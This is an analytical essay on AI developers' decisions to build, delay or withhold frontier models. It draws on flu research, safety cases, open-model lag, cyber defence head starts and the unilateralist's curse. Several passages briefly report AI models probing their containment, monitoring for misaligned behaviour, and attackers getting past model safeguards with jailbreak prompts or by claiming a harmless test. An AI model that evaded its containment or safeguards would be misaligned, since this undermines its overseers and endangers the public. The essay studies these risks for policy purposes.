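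Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic strain. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for in wild viruses.

In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

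The researchers ended the pause after a year, in January 2013, arguing that governments had had time to review their rules. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided, including the US, to keep waiting. The US government paused funding for some similar research in 2014 and resumed it under a new review process in 2017.

Most of the early argument was about publication, when both viruses already existed. Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani later asked whether anyone should make such viruses, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They estimated that ten laboratories doing such work for a decade would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one accidental infection. They also applied the Nuremberg Code's principle that a risky experiment must offer benefits no other method could provide. The code is a set of rules for experiments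 on people, drawn up after the Second World War.

That test is useful for AI. The gpt-oss study passes it, because a developer cannot learn how dangerous retraining makes a model without retraining one. Work on deliberately flawed models passes if the models are weak. A company would find it much harder to show that it needs its most capable model to speed up research in general, since it could use an older model and accept slower progress.

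AI also differs from flu research in other ways. Researchers can study flu without making a virus airborne, but a developer may be unable to build a model that is good at programming without also making it good at hacking. The main hazard in the H5N1 papers was the method, because a competent laboratory could follow it. With AI, the weights are usually the greater hazard, because few organisations can afford to repeat the training. Keeping methods secret therefore improves safety less in AI than in flu research, and protecting against theft improves it more.

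A virus also can't search for weaknesses in its containment, as OpenAI's models have done. The flu researchers lost time by pausing, but they had no customers to lose. Thirty-nine people could halt most of a small academic field by signing a letter, but a similar pause in AI would need the agreement of companies that compete for billions of dollars, and probably of governments that see the technology as a military asset.

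### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Those rivals are also the most common reason for building anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. This argument depends on four premises.

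| Premise | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| **Someone else will build it soon** | Rivals have the money, chips and methods, and no law or agreement will stop them |
| **The other developer would be worse** | Its safeguards, security or intentions are worse, on evidence that outsiders can check |
| **Building it changes what the other developer does** | The rival gives up, falls behind at a decisive moment or copies better safeguards |
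| **Building it does not help or hurry the other developer** | The weights and methods stay secret, and the rival does not speed up in response |

If a developer decides not to build a general model, a rival is likely to build one anyway, because the competition is close. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than a year. A rival is less likely to build an unusual model designed for one purpose, because it might never think of making one.

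It is harder to establish whether the rival would be worse. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI seemed to have very bad security, but that other AI companies were not much better. Being slightly more careful than the rival would not justify much extra risk.

Many versions of the argument leave out the effect on the rival. Suppose developer A thinks its model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and developer B's has a 20% chance. If A's model replaces B's, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If B builds its model anyway and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. To justify adding its own model, A would have to reduce B's risk from 20% to about 11%, such as by sharing safety methods or winning better rules. A race that only one developer can win would be closer to replacement, but companies that sell similar products usually add to one another's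 risks.

The premise about secrecy can fail if rumours of the model spread or if someone steals it. Rumours of an unreleased Claude reportedly made OpenAI hurry, before ChatGPT's launch made Google hurry. Theft would be worse, because it would give the more dangerous developer a model it might otherwise have needed another year to build.

Every rival can make the same argument. B may believe that its own model has the 10% risk and A's the 20%. Each then builds to protect the world from the other, and at least one of them is wrong about which model is safer. A Chinese laboratory can make the argument about American companies, just as those companies can make it about China. A careless developer that believes it is careful can therefore make the argument as easily as a careful one.

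A better test is whether the developer would stop if its rivals agreed to stop. If it would keep building anyway, its rivals are not its real reason for building. A developer that builds only because its rivals will should want an enforceable agreement and should say in advance what terms it would accept.

### Safety cases for training

One proposed condition is that a developer should justify a training run before continuing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it. OpenAI applied it to frontier reinforcement-learning runs in its guidelines of 28 September 2026, which 卜 describes in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

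| Stage | What the guidelines propose |
|---|---|
| **Before a run starts or continues** | The team makes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissent, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. |
| **During a run** | Monitors look for misaligned behaviour. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter. |
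| **After a serious incident** | Researchers run experiments to find the cause. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings. |

The leaders with a veto include the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The person in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and this counts in performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

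Under these rules, the two employees whose emails executives dismissed could have written a formal dissent, and the team would have had to reply. An automatic pause also removes the delay while staff decide whether an alert matters. But Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

thezvi thought the full list would be miles ahead of current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, because the people who now have it all come from senior management. He would also treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That is a sensible change, as a failed escape is good evidence about what a model is inclined to do.

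A more serious gap is that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted, while Pachocki expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from pretraining. A company could therefore follow every rule and still create a dangerous ability before it had to write a safety case. OpenAI could close the gap by requiring a simpler safety case before pretraining, based on smaller models and on the security of the weights, and a full safety case before anyone uses the resulting model.

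Outsiders have started to check some of this work. Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. It can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

### Shared limits on capability

A safety case restrains only the company that writes it, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. The post appeared on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay on perplexity, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

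Altman and Brockman want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, in addition to the thresholds at which developers would have to prove their safeguards. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system may be impossible to control if it is far beyond people's understanding. They write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they invite other laboratories to make the same commitment.

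OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could instead agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year. A yearly cap slows all developers whether or not safety research succeeds, but it also lets them continue if the research fails. Thresholds stop developers until they meet a condition, which protects better if the condition is strict.

OpenAI suggests making the first threshold conditional on people being able to monitor what a model is doing. Pachocki's example is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He prefers to measure capability by perplexity because new abilities tend to follow it. A developer can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop before the model crosses the limit, whereas tests of hacking or biology may reveal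 a problem only when the model is finished.

But perplexity would have missed much of the recent progress. thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's gains came mostly from later training and reasoning. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable without improving its score. The measure also becomes less informative near its floor, which is set by the part of the data that no model could predict. Nobody knows where the floor is, and close to it a small change in the score could mean a large change in ability.

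PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief shares Pachocki's concern about comparing scores, and that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Without a proposed limit, a rival cannot tell what it would be agreeing to. An auditor could make the scores comparable by testing every company's base model on the same secret text and correcting for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. A usable limit would also need tests of finished models, so that progress after pretraining counts towards it.

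### Calls to stop training

Some people want developers to stop before agreeing on any of these measures. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This condition for starting again is clearer than a fixed number of months, though people would disagree about when it had been met.

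In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He argued that OpenAI admits it does not fully understand a product it considers a threat to humanity. thezvi thought Uthmeier was confusing several issues, and some commentators doubted that the case could overcome the constitutional protection of free speech. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

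The case for stopping is strongest if overseers cannot reliably check a model more capable than themselves, because each new model then adds danger even if nobody releases it. The main objection is that if only one company halted, by choice or under one state's order, everyone else would keep training. A general halt would avoid that problem but would need verification across companies and countries. It would also delay medical and scientific benefits, as well as safety research that requires more capable models.

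Amodei rejects a general stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", but has accepted a delay. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January while it improves security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He called the six-week delay a substantial concession in such a close race. Anthropic's newly listed shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and would stop altogether if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely.

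## How long withholding lasts and what the time is worth

Anthropic plans to spend the weeks before its next pretraining run improving security and alignment. Developers that hold back finished models also hope somebody will use the time to prepare. How much a delay achieves depends on how soon others have an equivalent model and what people do before then.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several believable paragraphs. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full weights on 5 November, an approach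 it called staged release.

Many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, took the decision more seriously and estimated how long others would need to copy the model. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics chips a month to train. Eighty rented chips could therefore train it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the extra time. But a foreign government trying to sway an election could easily pay $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He did not decide whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

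The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was more critical. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists instead of academics, and had published a list of possible misuses without a proper risk assessment. OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, in which researchers keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. EFF replied that no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, so no finite delay would reduce the risk.

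Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, announced a reproduction of the model in June but decided not to publish it. He later co-founded Conjecture, the company with the infohazard policy. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a model of the same size that cost about $50,000 to train. OpenAI's lead over anyone willing to publish had lasted about six months. It withheld its own weights for another 11 weeks, which protected very little. Shevlane observes that staged release depends on coordination, and OpenAI could not make the Brown researchers wait.

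When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it accepted that it could not see every threat. It had also used the delay to study detection, and its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not good enough to rely on alone. EFF was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that a delay could achieve nothing. But the Brown copy did not lead to any well-known misuse either, so GPT-2 was probably too weak to help propagandists much. The episode shows that a lead can last for months even when copying is cheap, but we can learn little from it about the value of delaying a dangerous model.

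### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure a lag as the time between two models with equal scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

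Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, found that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months, or about 8 points, since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Comparisons between individual models are rough. Kimi K2.6's range on the index is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

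The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it lagged further behind in general ability than in hacking.

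| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, short cyber tasks** | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| **AISI, simulated attack** | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| **CAISI, general ability** | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. General benchmarks may underestimate it. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight.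 However, the essay notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The first close competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. Both OpenAI models were closed and had safeguards.

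Open models took longer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's July model tried to exploit 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, which the best closed models did for 20 flaws on average. But it did complete the 32-step attack once in ten attempts.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese laboratory had ever publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the wait.

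Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures". If so, Anthropic's lead over open weights lasted nearly five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or about six from Anthropic's first internal use of it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests a longer lead, because it puts GLM-5.3 level on cyber tasks with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counting back from late August, that is before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Lambert's claim is too strong, although GLM-5.3 can clearly do dangerous work.

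### Why dangerous use may not follow the scores

Attackers may not need a model as capable as the leading one. The security company AISLE gave eight other models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight, including a small open model from OpenAI, recognised the flaw. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for them. Searching a whole operating system is harder, and so is turning a flaw into a reliable attack. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 beat Claude at detecting one common type of flaw, but that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks.

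Criminals also care about privacy and price. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model criminals can run themselves, without guardrails, could help with many stages of an attack. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can make up for some lack of skill by running a cheap model many times.

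Attackers can also misuse closed models. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company. They apparently got round some safeguards by telling the models they were in a harmless test. The time a developer has before misuse begins can therefore end when it sells its own model, months before an open equivalent exists.

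Dangerous use also lags behind test scores for other reasons. Lambert points out that an attacker with a working exploit for the Firefox browser still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. Companies may also detect an intruder, whereas AISI's simulated network has no active defenders.

### Theft and leaks

If someone steals the weights, the developer's lead ends at once. Suppose rivals would need 12 months to build an equivalent model. With a 2% chance of theft each month, the lead would last a little under 11 months on average, and with a 10% chance, about seven. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that relies on a long lead has to spend heavily on security.

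Rivals might also copy a model through its outputs. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios.

Information about flaws can also leak. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, planned to fix two critical flaws before disclosing them. One company that knew about the plan released its repaired version early, revealing the flaws more than six hours ahead of schedule, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, whom Sundararajan cites in *Black October*, said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

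### A worked example of a head start

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Project Glasswing as a window of time for defenders. A simple calculation shows what such a window is worth. If defenders know of *N* flaws, repair *r* of them a month and have a lead of *L* months, the share they repair in time is *rL*/*N*, up to 100%. The table uses an invented total of 6,000 flaws.

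| Invented repair rate | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **250 a month** | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| **500 a month** | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| **1,000 a month** | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the repair rate does as much good as doubling the lead, and it is often easier, because a developer can pay for repairs but can't do much to slow its rivals. With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Open-source volunteers have far less capacity, as Glasswing's patch rate of 12% showed. At 500 repairs a month, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would be enough to fix only about 4% of the invented flaws.

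Defenders also keep finding new flaws. If they find *d* more each month, the share they repair falls to *rL*/(*N* + *dL*). With 500 repairs and 1,000 discoveries a month, a 12-month lead lets them repair a third of the total, and no lead is long enough to repair half. According to Mother Jones, some of the biggest technology providers and open-source projects now typically report 600 critical flaws a month, up from a couple of dozen. In October Altman said he no longer thought people could fix all the bugs, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

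A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. In a similar test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that updates its computers once a quarter may be in more danger after a fix is published than before. In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that deploying fixes is now the hard part.

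Because an attacker may need only one flaw, repairing half of them may reduce the danger by much less than half. Suppose a network starts with five exploitable flaws and defenders repair a random half of all known flaws. The chance that at least one of the five remains is 97%. It falls to 41% if they repair 90% of all flaws, and to about 5% if they repair 99%. A head start is therefore worth much more if defenders can repair all or nearly all the flaws, or can predict which ones attackers will find first.

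### Whether the Mythos delay helped

The PHP flaws show how much defenders can miss during a head start. People had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004, but nobody made one work until 2026, when researchers using OpenAI and Google models did. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. By then Glasswing had been running for more than six months, and the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for several weeks. Even so, researchers with leading closed models apparently found the flaws before criminals did, which is what supporters of a head start hope for.

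The PHP emergency was one of many that month, which security workers called "Black October". The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Microsoft issued its largest ever software update, covering more than 1,400 flaws, and that a hacker used an AI tool against hundreds of organisations.

A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to speed up existing trends without causing a sudden rise in risk. After Black October he largely stood by this view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for such expensive disruption.

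One weakness in his comparison is that Mozilla, Microsoft and others had spent months repairing flaws with the help of closed models by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had been openly released in April, attackers could have used it on software without those repairs. The lack of a disaster after August is good evidence against the most frightening predictions about GLM-5.3, but it can't show that the earlier delay was unnecessary. Two months is also a short time to judge by, since criminals need time to build new tools.

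### Why biology is different

Once programmers have written a patch, they can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through trials, and factories have to make each dose, before it protects anyone. The first widely approved COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and they built on years of earlier research. Better ventilation and disease surveillance would help against many pathogens but would take years to install. A lead of four to seven months is therefore much less useful to biological defenders than to software defenders.

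The lead may also be a different length in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. A model's help with biology is dangerous only if someone can do the laboratory work, and that requirement may delay the harm even after the weights are public.

Refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A security engineer often has to build an attack to prove that a flaw is real, so a filter that blocks attackers also blocks legitimate work. Most people who develop vaccines, tests or protective equipment don't need instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A developer can therefore sell a model with strict biological filters for years without much harm to defence. It can't enforce those filters if it releases the weights, so in biology withholding the weights is often more important than withholding access to the model.

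### When a delay prevents harm

Delaying a model's release prevents harm if defenders use the time to prepare, or if the delay shortens the period in which people are exposed to a danger that will eventually end. Otherwise, the world is no better prepared when the model comes out, and the delay only postpones the harm.

Suppose biological defences will be ready in 60 months, and that until then a public model would add a 0.1% chance of a pandemic each month. Both figures are invented. Releasing the model now gives a 5.8% chance of a pandemic before the defences are ready. Releasing it after six months gives 5.3%, even though the defences would still be far from ready. If the pandemic killed 30 million people, roughly Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19, the delay would reduce expected deaths by about 170,000.

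This benefit disappears if nobody starts work on the defences until the model is public. The defences are then ready 60 months after release, and the risk is 5.8% with or without a delay. EFF's concern that secrecy would leave the public ignorant is strongest in this case. A developer can avoid much of the problem by describing the danger while it withholds the model. The benefit also ends as soon as a rival publishes an equivalent, so a developer with a four-month lead can't gain six months of safety by waiting six months. The developer also has to weigh any gain in safety against the benefits the public loses during the delay.

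A delay can also lead to a larger jump later. Suppose models improve by one step a month, and defenders, once they have access, adapt to one step at a time and need a month for each. If a developer releases each of six steps as soon as it is ready, people are exposed to each for one month, a total of six step-months. If it keeps all six private and then releases them together, defenders adapt to the first after one month and to the last after six. The total is then 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 step-months, more than three times as much.

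If defenders have private access throughout, only the newest step is unfamiliar to them when the model is released, and the total is one step-month. A delay of the same length can therefore be much better or much worse than gradual release, depending on who can use the model in the meantime. The calculation treats all steps as equally dangerous and assumes that private access reaches everyone who needs it. But a hospital or a volunteer programmer without access may face all the steps at once on the day of release.

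## Who should make the decision

The developer usually decides alone when to release a model, so a hospital that the release could harm has no say. People who never buy the developer's products may suffer much of the harm if it decides badly. Competitors, evaluators, courts and governments could all share the decision, and in 2026 the US government forced its way into it.

### The unilateralist's curse

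Suppose six developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 47%. If one release is enough to cause the harm, the most optimistic developer's judgment determines whether it happens.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, *N* agents each want to act only if the action would benefit everyone, and each estimates the benefit with random error. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single agent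 acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents acts about half the time.

The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that they all care about the common good, and that the result is the same whoever acts. None of this is quite true of AI companies. They profit from their own releases, and their safeguards differ. Their errors aren't independent because they build similar models, hire one another's staff and use some of the same evaluators, so a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them. If the six developers always made the same mistake, the chance of any release would fall from 47% to 10%, but the chance that all six would release would rise from one in a million to 10%.

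Competition also connects developers' decisions, because one developer's release makes the next look more urgent and less risky. Commercial pressure can also push every developer's estimate in the same direction. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance of at least one release would be 74%, so the 47% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence or by voting. If a release required a majority of the six and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.13%. A developer can also correct for the curse on its own by demanding stronger evidence when more companies could make the same choice. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that an agent should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there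 are two agents, and one standard deviation above zero when there are four.

A reply on LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that sensible agents also learn from what others have not done. If five competent rivals have had a similar model for months without releasing it, a sixth developer should wonder whether they know of a reason not to, though it can learn from their restraint only if it knows they have the model.

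A vote among only those able to release a dangerous model would be biased towards release, because it would exclude any company that had decided not to build one. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, and also ask whether everyone the decision affects should have a say.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite error. If six reviewers each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, and any of them could block it, they would block 47% of safe models.

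The main objection to deferring to the group is that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that even Bostrom and colleagues doubt that deference would have improved history. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. The objection is a good defence of the employees who told Axios about unreleased models, because a company can survive an unwelcome leak, but a much weaker defence of publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can undo.

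### Commercial pressure and publicity

A developer's interests differ from the public's even when its judgement is good. In the earlier worked example, society lost $21 billion on balance from a release without safeguards and gained $13 billion from a release with them. Suppose the developer earned a quarter of the public's benefit as revenue and could pay for only 1% of the damage from an attack. It would expect to make $4.6 billion without safeguards, slightly less with them because the filters would put off some customers, and nothing by holding the model back. Releasing the model without safeguards would therefore be the most profitable choice for the company, even though it would be the worst for everyone else.

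Investors add to this pressure. By late June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. These are allegations, but they match the account of the two employees whose warnings about monitoring went unheeded.

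Developers can also profit from caution, so critics have long suspected that withholding a model is a form of advertising. Academics said so about GPT-2, and Altman said much the same about Mythos. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced that it would delay its next training run, though a single day's price is weak evidence of why investors bought.

Anthropic's motive is hard to establish, so it is better to check its claim of danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that independent groups confirmed some of the cyber risks Anthropic had described. If the announcement was also advertising, it backfired. The Decoder traces the government's interest in controlling these models to the launch of Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic lost its newest products two months later because of that interest.

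### The order against Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called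 this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

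Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said CAISI, a testing centre elsewhere in the department, had made the government's technical assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

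The public evidence suggests that the order was an overreaction, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Strong safeguards, however, would not prove that the model was safe enough to sell.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Officials approved access for some US organisations on 26 June, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners.

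### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited two rules. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered almost every foreigner. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

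Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or code. The Commerce Department could argue that access amounts to release because of the risk of distillation. But the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the US as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

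Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic. He called the legal authority plausible but thought the facts were unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

The legal case for the order was probably strongest for internal use, because employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology, as the Harvard article accepts. The order stopped Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models, but US citizens and permanent residents at the company did not need a licence. For 18 days, they could keep working with a model that no member of the public could use. The AI Futures Project thinks the order may have delayed internal use but did not delay development.

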